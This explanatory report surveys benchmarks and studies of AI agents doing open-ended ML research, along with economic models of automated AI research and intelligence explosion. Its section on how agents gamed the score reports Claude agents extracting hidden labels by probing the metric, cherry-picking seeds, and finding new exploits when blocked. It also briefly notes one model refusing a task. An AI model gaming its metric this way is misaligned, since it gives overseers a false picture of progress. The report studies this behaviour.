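Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a news article from November 2026, describes a benchmark of the same name that tests whether agents can work without a ready-made score. Synthetic Sciences, the startup behind it, gives an agent an open machine-learning problem, 12 hours, H100 chips, and collections of papers and datasets. The agent has to design its own experiments and measure of progress, and decide how far to trust the results, without seeing the criteria for the final evaluation. One of the 25 problems is to pre-train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the loss.

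Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of five models, with a normalized average of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. An agent could do poorly because it had no good method, or because it had one but chose another based on its own metric. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, which should help others distinguish between these two causes.

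Agents also struggle when someone else has divided the work into separate tasks. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 29 tasks from a language-model lab, ranging from pre-training to serving a finished assistant. Fable 5.2 again did best, reaching human-expert level in 3.4% of its attempts.

### Is the missing score to blame?

Several of the failures also occur on tasks with a score. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 36 optimization tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agents could run a scoring script at any time, but many still stopped early or used up their time without a valid solution. An agent's persistence in measuring and editing predicted its final result better than the quality of its first attempt did. Kirgis and colleagues cite another scored benchmark, PostTrainBench, on which people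 had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. So a missing score can't be the main reason that agents manage their budgets badly.

A score is also not enough to make agents rethink their approach. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, agents had a well-defined metric but preferred local adjustments to larger design changes, and they needed human "babysitting". About half of Lee and colleagues' problems required improving a measurable quantity, and no agent fully succeeded on those either. Owen and Bye's agents also had scores but couldn't match SDPO.

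Task length is part of the explanation. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that agents can match human baselines on short, well-defined tasks but fall behind experts over longer periods. Yet some agents do well on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 kept making progress on Prime Intellect's speedrun for three days, but in the shadow evaluations it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. With a similar harness, an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app, a long task with no numerical score but an easily recognizable result.

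The speedrun and the app each had a clear goal that the agent could approach in small steps. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer and replace its plan when the evidence no longer supported it. The reviewing agent rated each draft, so the agents had a rough score of their own, but it was low every time and they couldn't tell from it which new direction to take.

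Most of the failures therefore seem to come from long, open-ended work in general. The missing score probably makes them worse, because an agent that abandons a good idea after a weak test gets no later signal that this was a mistake. Nobody has yet measured how much worse, but Synthetic Sciences could by letting half the agents see FrontierML's final evaluation while they work and giving both groups the same problems, time and chips.

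## Can research judgment be measured, or replaced by a metric?

A decision that has no score when a researcher makes it may still get one later. If she chooses between two experiments and somebody runs both, the results show which was better. Several groups have tested AI models' judgment this way, or with substitutes for this method. If the tests work, labs could train models to do well on them, and judgment would be less of an exception to hill-climbing than it seems.

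The tests differ mainly in what counts as the right answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and experts design experiments and compared the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals experienced researchers had preferred. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) asked which papers had gathered citations fastest. Anthropic had models suggest a next step at points where its own researchers had taken a detour.

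| What the models judged | Ground truth | Best result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments to run | Scores on hidden test data, and the compute needed to reach them | Claude Opus 5.5: 2.3 times as efficient | Best expert attempt on each task |
| Which proposal is better | Preferences of ten AI safety researchers | Claude Fable 5: 60% correct | 77% |
| Which paper had more impact | Growth in citations | All models did poorly | None |
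| What to do next in a project | Verdict of a Claude model that knew how the project went | Claude Mythos Preview: preferred 64% of the time | The researcher's actual choice |

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate judgment from coding skill. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the reports, but can't write or run experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on one H100 chip. The human experts worked through the same coding agent. Each attempt had a limit of 40 hours of chip time and five days.

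The eight tasks are secret so that models can't learn the answers, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had left out of the set. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens to train a small model, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. If every language got an equal share of the training text, the model would train on the Zulu text between four and five times. The researcher has to decide whether that is too much repetition, and how to filter out spam and cookie notices without losing good text.

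Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by how much compute each needed to reach the weaker one's final score. If an expert finishes with a score after 40 hours of chip time and a model first reaches that score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is $40/20 = 2$. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert's final result in about 17 hours. It refused one task, so its average covers the other seven.

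The human baseline for each task is the best of at least two expert attempts, and 24 experts took part. Results varied a lot between tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent speedup is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

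More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results would make it stop. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. In a separate test, models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the main study and predicted their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between earlier experiments in the same attempt. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, while even a perfect predictor would average at least 0.21 because of random variation. Models have reached an error about halfway between these two figures.

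The strongest experts still handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The experts measured the noise in their first experiment and later ignored any gains smaller than that.

The tasks also didn't bring out much originality from anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% were new combinations of known components, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a known component.

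### Choosing projects

TASTE is about choosing which project is worth doing, a decision that someone else has already made in TasteVal. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Nobody carried out the projects, so the benchmark measures agreement with these researchers and can't show whether their scores were right.

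The researchers often disagreed. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, members of the other pair agreed with that researcher 68% of the time.

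The final benchmark has 92 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these judgments, so 77% is the figure to compare with Fable 5's 60%.

With so few comparisons, the uncertainty on each model's score is about 10 percentage points either way. The other models all scored close to chance, and Fable 5 may be only slightly better. But Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, which suggests that it has some relevant knowledge to reason from.

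Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and Fable 5 did much better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It was right on 69% of those 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, where both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers could perhaps train this tendency away.

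A lab would like to use such a model to score new ideas. Suppose it enters 16 proposals in a knockout tournament, where the best proposal must win four comparisons. A judge that is right 60% of the time in each comparison would pick the best proposal with a probability of $0.6^4$, or 13%. The probability is 35% at 77% accuracy and 6% for a coin toss. Real judges would probably do worse, because strong proposals are harder to tell apart than the benchmark's pairs. Even the experts would usually eliminate the best proposal, which is a good reason to run small tests of several ideas before choosing one.

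Some of the experts' disagreement could be reduced. From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Experiments could settle some of the factual disagreements. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently, and experiments can't determine how much novelty should count.

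Mahajan and colleagues used citations instead of expert opinion. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each accumulated citations over 15 months. Models then compared the papers' core ideas without seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly.

Citations are easy to count, but a famous lab can attract them even with a mediocre idea. Mahajan and colleagues themselves call the metric flawed. They also started from papers with at least 20 citations, so the test leaves out complete failures, which are the projects a lab most wants to avoid.

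### The next step in a real project

Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as working out why a model did badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which was also given the end of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

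Anthropic warns that this comparison is not like-for-like, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison is more useful for tracking progress between models, which is how Anthropic presents it.

The ground truth is also weaker than in TasteVal. The judge could see where the researcher's choice led, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how those would have turned out. It may also share some of the other Claude models' mistaken assumptions.

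### Why good scores and failed projects can coexist

The same model can perform very differently on different tests. The original authors rejected Claude Opus 4.8's papers in the shadow evaluations, but the model had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best experts. Unlike the shadow evaluations, TasteVal supplied a reliable score, which usually took less than 10 minutes to compute.

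Such a score makes mistakes easier to undo. Suppose a project has 40 decision points and an agent chooses well at 95% of them. If the score exposes each bad choice after one experiment, the agent needs about 42 experiments instead of 40. If the agent can't detect its bad choices and any one of them ruins the project, its chance of success is $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. Real projects fall between these two cases, but small differences in judgment matter much more when errors go undetected.

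Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to measuring how much a missing score hurts performance. On four tasks, they described the goal but hid the metric and the validation data. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

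Both models responded by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real result poorly. Agents can therefore build a proxy when they know roughly what the goal is, and stronger models seem to choose better ones.

This result is a good argument for the hopeful side, because if efficiency keeps doubling every three months, models at half efficiency are only three months behind. But the models were still given the problem and told that a hidden score existed, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do if they also had to choose the question.

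Choosing the question may be a separate skill. Opus 5 slightly exceeded the expert baseline on those four TasteVal tasks when it could see the score, but was close to chance on TASTE. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Social science differs from AI research in many ways, but the split between the two skills is similar.

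### A safety problem with a score

A lab can try to turn a vague problem into one that needs less judgment, rather than try to measure that judgment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an ambitious attempt that Anthropic published in April 2026.

Wen and colleagues studied a problem from AI safety. If AI models become smarter than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. To test this immediately, the researchers used a weak model in place of the person. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one about 4 billion. On the main dataset, the task was to decide which of two chatbot responses is better.

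The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy with the method under test, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

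Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days. With the invented accuracies above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They ran in separate sandboxes, shared findings and code, and could check their PGR as often as they liked.

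The gap is impressive, but it is partly due to the setup. The researchers adapted existing methods, while the agents could combine methods and invent new ones. The agents also had many more working hours. A stronger comparison would give a team of researchers the same budget and let them try to invent a method too.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. Suppose the weak model prefers response A, and it is right about 70% of similar examples. The strong model, before any training, gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

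$$P(A) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

The strong model then trains on a label that leans towards B, which corrects the weak model's probable mistake. After training, the agents' program uses the improved model to re-estimate the errors and repeats the process.

### Taste or diversity?

The agents did better when the team gave each one a different research direction to start with. Without these directions, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR.

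The directions were vague, and more detailed guidance seemed to make results worse. In less thorough experiments during development, agents did worse when the team gave them a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas Claude had generated beforehand. Many of those ideas sounded reasonable but didn't work, and an agent committed to one couldn't change course after early bad results.

Wen and colleagues suggest from this experience that good results may depend less on taste than on diversity. Several directions they had expected to fail did well. Each training run in this project took less than two hours, so the agents could try many directions. If a run took a month, choosing the nine directions would matter much more.

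Agents still needed judgment to pursue a direction. The team says an evolutionary search, which keeps and alters ideas based only on their scores, might drop a good idea because a badly chosen setting made training unstable. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. Diversity helps a lab find more ideas to test, but a person or an agent still has to test each one fairly.

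### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The team took two of the agents' methods from the chat dataset and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only the hyperparameters. The method with the highest PGR worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's answers from before training, and those were much weaker on coding. The best method's success on two new datasets is better evidence of real progress than the 0.97, since the agents had optimized against that score for days.

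Anthropic also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using chat data and the infrastructure it uses to train its products. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model gave A a 50% chance, the estimate would stay at 70%, the weak model's reliability.

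The team suspects it drew out those preferences badly, since it made the model answer with a single token without reasoning first. One unsuccessful attempt can't show that the method is useless at scale. But so far there is no evidence that any of the agents' methods improves production training, and Anthropic didn't report a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

### How the agents gamed the score

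The team had tried to make its datasets hard to exploit. In the coding data, for example, half the solutions at each level of difficulty were correct, so a model couldn't score well by guessing that hard problems had wrong solutions. The agents still found several exploits that nobody on the team had predicted:

- **Popular answers:** on mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
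- **Recognizing the source:** on coding, they grouped the solutions by which AI model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often right.
- **Running the code:** they wrote and ran tests for the coding solutions, which gave them the labels without either model's help.
- **Lucky seeds:** they trained with many random seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.
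- **Extracting labels:** they changed one test prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued. When the team blocked one exploit, the agents found others.

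Some shortcuts also worked on test data from different sources, which researchers often use to detect overfitting. For example, the most common answer to a problem may be a good guess on many mathematics datasets. The team therefore recommends hill-climbing on several kinds of data and testing the final methods on entirely new ones.

### Is designing evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from "proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". They use "evals" to mean metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting, along with the models and data behind those metrics. Their own project supports this conclusion. The agents overtook the human baseline within days of getting a suitable metric, but the team built three datasets and trusted only one for hill-climbing, because the agents had found too many ways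 to exploit the other two.

The claim is less certain beyond this project. Weak-to-strong training was already unusually easy to score, since the team knew the correct labels and could hide them. Much of alignment research concerns future models, for which nobody has correct labels. Pre-training research, by contrast, has a well-established metric in validation loss. The harder problem there is often finding out whether gains on small models carry over to larger ones, which takes compute as well as a good evaluation.

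People have fewer decisions to make when a good metric is possible. In this project, they chose the problem, models, datasets, scoring rule and starting directions, and the agents designed all the experiments. A lab that could repeat this on many problems would need far less human judgment per experiment.

However, each remaining decision matters more. Picking a bad metric can waste all 800 hours of the agents' work, compared with a few hours for a bad experiment. The researcher may not notice the mistake, because the score will keep improving.

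Part of research judgment is knowing what the metric is for. Running code to find out whether it works would be good practice in a software project, but here it defeated the purpose, because the team wanted to learn how to train a model when no such check exists. The PGR formula can't distinguish the two cases, so people had to read what the agents had done and decide whether it counted.

Agents might also take over the design of metrics. In TasteVal, they built usable proxies when the metric was missing, though METR's researchers had models design evaluations for them and found none useful. A lab could search for a better metric by giving agents several candidates and checking which one leads to methods that work in production. At $18,000 each, 20 candidates would cost $360,000, which a frontier lab could easily afford. The production tests would be slower and more expensive, and the lab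 would still need a way to tell whether a production model had improved in the way that mattered.

Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to their problem would help with research that has no metric. A strong model might learn from researchers' unreliable opinions about proposals and become a better judge than they are. But to confirm that it had, a lab would need to know which proposals were better, and for these problems it usually doesn't. It could test the model on problems with known answers and assume that its judgment carries over to the rest. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators calls such transfer uncertain.

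## What does success on scored tasks predict about automating AI research?

Suppose agents became a hundred times faster than people at every scored task and no better at anything else. AI research as a whole might then go twice as fast or fifty times as fast, depending on how the scored and unscored work interact. Forecasters model this in several ways, and much of their disagreement comes from their assumptions about the unscored work.

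### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program you can't speed up limits how fast the whole program can run. Say that a share $s$ of a project's time goes to scored work, and agents make that work $k$ times faster. The unscored work takes as long as before, so the speedup for the whole project is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

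| Share of time that is scored | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Scored work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If half the work is scored, making agents 100 times faster at scored work instead of 10 times faster barely changes the pace of research. New records on scored benchmarks would then predict almost nothing about that pace. If 99% of the work is scored, the same improvement makes research more than five times faster.

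The share has to be measured in the time a project takes from start to finish, not in lines of code or chip-hours. In the hypothetical lab with the new dataset, tuning used most of the compute but only a quarter of the time.

Amdahl's law also gives the minimum share of working time that AI must speed up to produce a given overall gain. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if AI did its part instantly, that gain would require it to take over tasks that used to fill at least 75% of their time. If the true gain was only twofold, the minimum would be 50%. These shares include unscored work that AI helps with, so they don't measure $s$.

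*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter figure from Anthropic, which reported that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, its R&D would go 1.35 times as fast. The fourfold estimate can still be right, because AI also speeds up work that people direct closely.

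The law assumes that unscored work stays fixed, but it can grow. A project might have 90 hours of scored work and 10 hours of decisions and review. If agents do the scored work 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, a speedup of 9.2 times. But if the agents produce so much that people need another 10 hours to review it, the project takes 20.9 hours and the speedup falls to 4.8 times. Anthropic's trouble with code review is an example.

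A researcher with better judgment about which experiments to run needs fewer of them. One commenter in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts this but argues that the slowest step can still hold up the whole process.

### Can scored work replace unscored work?

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but a lab can change the mix. If hill-climbing takes almost no effort, a researcher no longer has to spend two weeks choosing which 10 of 200 ideas to test, because agents can test all 200. Today's share of scored work is then a poor guide to the future share, since labs will shift effort towards whatever agents do easily.

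How much this helps depends on whether the abundant work can replace the scarce work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so a baker with only two eggs can't make more cakes by using more flour. A higher $\sigma$ means one input can replace the other more easily, as when a builder who is short of bricks uses more timber.

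Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to AI research. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them. With unlimited AI labor and $\sigma$ below 1, research output can reach at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the staff could produce alone. If agents can do only scored tasks, $\alpha$ is the scored share.

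Suppose that $\alpha$ is 90%. The staff used to cover everything and can now concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, which therefore get ten times as much effort as before. If $\sigma$ is zero, output rises tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the abundance of automated work makes up for some of the remaining scarcity, and the ceiling is 100. But a lab only gets near that ceiling if it has a great deal of AI labor, as these results from Tadepalli's formula show:

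| AI labor, compared with the staff's | Speedup if $\sigma$ = 0 | Speedup if $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 10 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. If the estimate is right, labs could end up near the bottom of the table, where substitution makes the most difference.

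Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for the tasks in a frontier lab. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from a model of how AI automation affects the economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling for a lab that has automated 90% of its tasks runs from 10 to over 700,000. The top figure mostly means that a lab would run out of AI labor long before it ran out of tasks that agents could do.

Agents' results so far are mixed. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, nine agents with vague starting directions and a good metric needed very little human judgment to beat the researchers' methods. In InnovationEval, 3,000 chip-hours of scored experiments did not make up for the missing idea behind SDPO. Scored experiments can probably substitute for judgment most easily when each one takes little time and compute. A lab can test every idea it has in five-minute runs, but it can't do that with runs that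 take weeks on thousands of chips.

Compute bottlenecks are one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra research labor can replace extra compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version of their model the two are strong substitutes, and in another they can hardly replace each other. The answer depends on whether small experiments are enough or whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. How far automated labor can speed up research therefore depends partly on whether results from small experiments transfer to larger scales.

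A lab could measure some of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. A much cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The lab could also ask them about doubling the amount of scored and unscored work.

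### The apple-picking model

Amdahl's law treats an agent as a fast worker that never runs out of useful things to do. Cunningham and Shetty's robot does run out, because it can only reach the low apples. In their model, each apple is a possible improvement to, say, a training recipe. People can eventually find any of them, while an agent can find only a share $\lambda$, however long it searches. After spending $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, the share of improvements still to find is

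$$\underbrace{\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}}_{\text{low apples}}+\underbrace{(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}}_{\text{high apples}},$$

where $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which people and agents find what they can reach.

Let $\lambda$ be 0.6, $r_H$ be 1 and $r_A$ be 10. One unit of spending on people alone would then find 63% of the improvements. An agent starts out finding them six times as fast per dollar, since it searches ten times as fast but can reach only 60% of them. Its advantage shrinks as the low apples run out. A lab should switch back to people when another dollar brings the same return either way, which happens at

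$$x_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}=\frac{1}{10}\ln 13.5\approx 0.26.$$

By then the agent has found about 56% of the improvements. It could find only another 4%, and the other 40% are out of its reach.

Running the agent again at the same cost finds 4% more, because the second run searches the same places, where little is left to find. People given that money would find about 10%. People would have to spend 0.81 units to match the first run and 0.91 units to match both runs together. If a lab kept spending on the agent alone, a person with the same budget would overtake the agent at about 0.92 units, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example.

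A more capable agent starts the process again. If a new model has a reach of 0.8, it can gain another 24 percentage points of the remaining 44 before it stalls too. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of models to bring a one-time jump in progress, whereas theories in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity predict a lasting increase in speed. The two patterns would be hard to tell apart from outside a lab, because new models and harnesses arrive so often that the jumps would blur together.

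The size of a jump is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that the agents of March 2026 could improve a frontier algorithm about as much as a week of professional work would, and in another place about as much as a month would.

### When does the robot grow fast enough?

If the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them makes the next robot taller. In Cunningham and Shetty's simplest version, each generation's reach rises by $\beta$ for every unit of apples harvested, once the harvest passes a minimum. The density of apples at the current reach is $f(\lambda)$. Progress sustains itself without more human work if

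$$f(\lambda)\,\beta>1.$$

Suppose this product stays at 1.5. If one generation reaches 0.02 higher than the last, the improvements it finds let the next reach another 0.03 higher, and the one after that another 0.045. If the product stays at 0.8 instead, the next two steps shrink to 0.016 and 0.0128, and the total gain never exceeds 0.1. Whether self-improvement takes off depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which success on tasks within that reach doesn't measure.

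The condition is a little too easy to meet while people can still reach higher than agents, because an agent that grows taller gains nothing from apples that people have already picked. If people have picked half of the apples above an agent's reach, then under the model's equations $f(\lambda)\beta$ must be more than 2.

### How well does the model fit real agents?

On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR saw agents improve quickly and then stall, and they had nearly stopped improving by the time they had spent $10,000. Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern less well, since it was still finding improvements after more than a week on Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun. The model's assumption that an agent's reach is fixed may fairly describe short runs but be too pessimistic for the newest agents on long ones.

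The equation also assumes that people are as likely to find a high apple as a low one. In practice, they take many of the low ones first, as the early speedrun records show. The equation therefore implies that an agent with a reach of 0.6 can always find 60% of whatever people have left. If people at a frontier lab have already taken most of the low apples, the agent will find much less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 did gain much less on the heavily optimized speedrun code, but this doesn't settle the point because nobody knows how much improvement was left.

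Research often creates new apples, as Muon did by giving other researchers something to refine. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries open up room for agents but leave this out of the model, where apples don't grow back. Including it would make agents more valuable in labs where people have many new ideas, and would make those ideas more valuable too.

People and agents also work separately in the equation. In the experiment with kernels for NVIDIA's H200 chip, however, a person's short questions preceded every large gain, so how far an agent gets may depend on who is asking the questions. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out this kind of help, though they expect fully autonomous work to matter more in the long run.

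Finally, the model treats AI labor as abundant, as Tadepalli points out. In METR's runs, experiments accounted for most of the cost, so a lab can't start more agents whenever it likes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that labs can run short of ways to divide the research and combine the results. Anthropic's nine agents had this problem when nobody gave them different starting directions.

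How easily agents can find improvements varies across areas of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect most of the remaining improvements in pre-training to be hard for agents to find, because it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale. They expect more easy improvements in elicitation, which means getting better results from a finished model through its prompts and harness, because tests there are cheap.

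### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and researchers. AI would have to take over new research tasks quickly enough (the capability condition), and the compute needed for each automated task would have to fall quickly enough (the efficiency condition). If agents only became more efficient, the tasks they can't do would limit progress, and if they only learned new tasks, the lab would have to spread the same chips over more work.

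Each condition requires a ratio above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he estimates a ratio of 3.45. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, 49% of the draws met both conditions, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws.

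If that is right, scored work may matter more than its share of researchers' time suggests, because making a model cheaper to run is some of the easiest work to score. Agents' success at it would help with the condition that is closest to failing. But some of these gains are limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve only twofold. If AI speeds up only such parts of model development, the result may be a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts limit progress.

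The capability estimate depends more directly on what success at one kind of task predicts about another. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He uses the distribution of task lengths to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

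This treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. An expert can compare two research proposals in far less time than it takes to improve a speedrun, yet most models were close to chance at choosing the better proposal. If the last tasks left to humans are short but have no score, models could reach longer time horizons and still fail at many of them.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's baseline rate, at which the share of research that needs people should shrink by about 65% in five months. Between March and August 2026, the share that Anthropic's AI did not complete on its own fell from 99% to 74%, a drop of only about 25%. At that rate, the capability ratio would be about 0.95 instead of 3.45, slightly too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Five months at one company is little evidence, and the staff may not yet delegate everything that AI could do. Still,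 the capability condition is probably less secure than the baseline implies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity overall, rather than which tasks AI can do. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that range, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

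The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value is probably below 9%. But fourfold is an average over the whole range, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold.

### Kapoor and Narayanan: faster, but not explosive

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who ran the shadow evaluations with their colleagues, expect agents to bring quick progress wherever a program can verify success, especially in making AI systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to lead to broad recursive self-improvement. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even making the work that suits AI a hundred times faster would speed up overall progress only a little. Researchers may not notice some bottlenecks until they reach them. For example, few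 people saw how important good reinforcement learning environments would be until labs needed them.

Their argument is strongest if unscored work takes up a large share of the time. If it takes half, they are right that a hundredfold speedup of the scored work achieves little overall. If it takes a tenth, the overall speedup is about ninefold, which is substantial, though not explosive.

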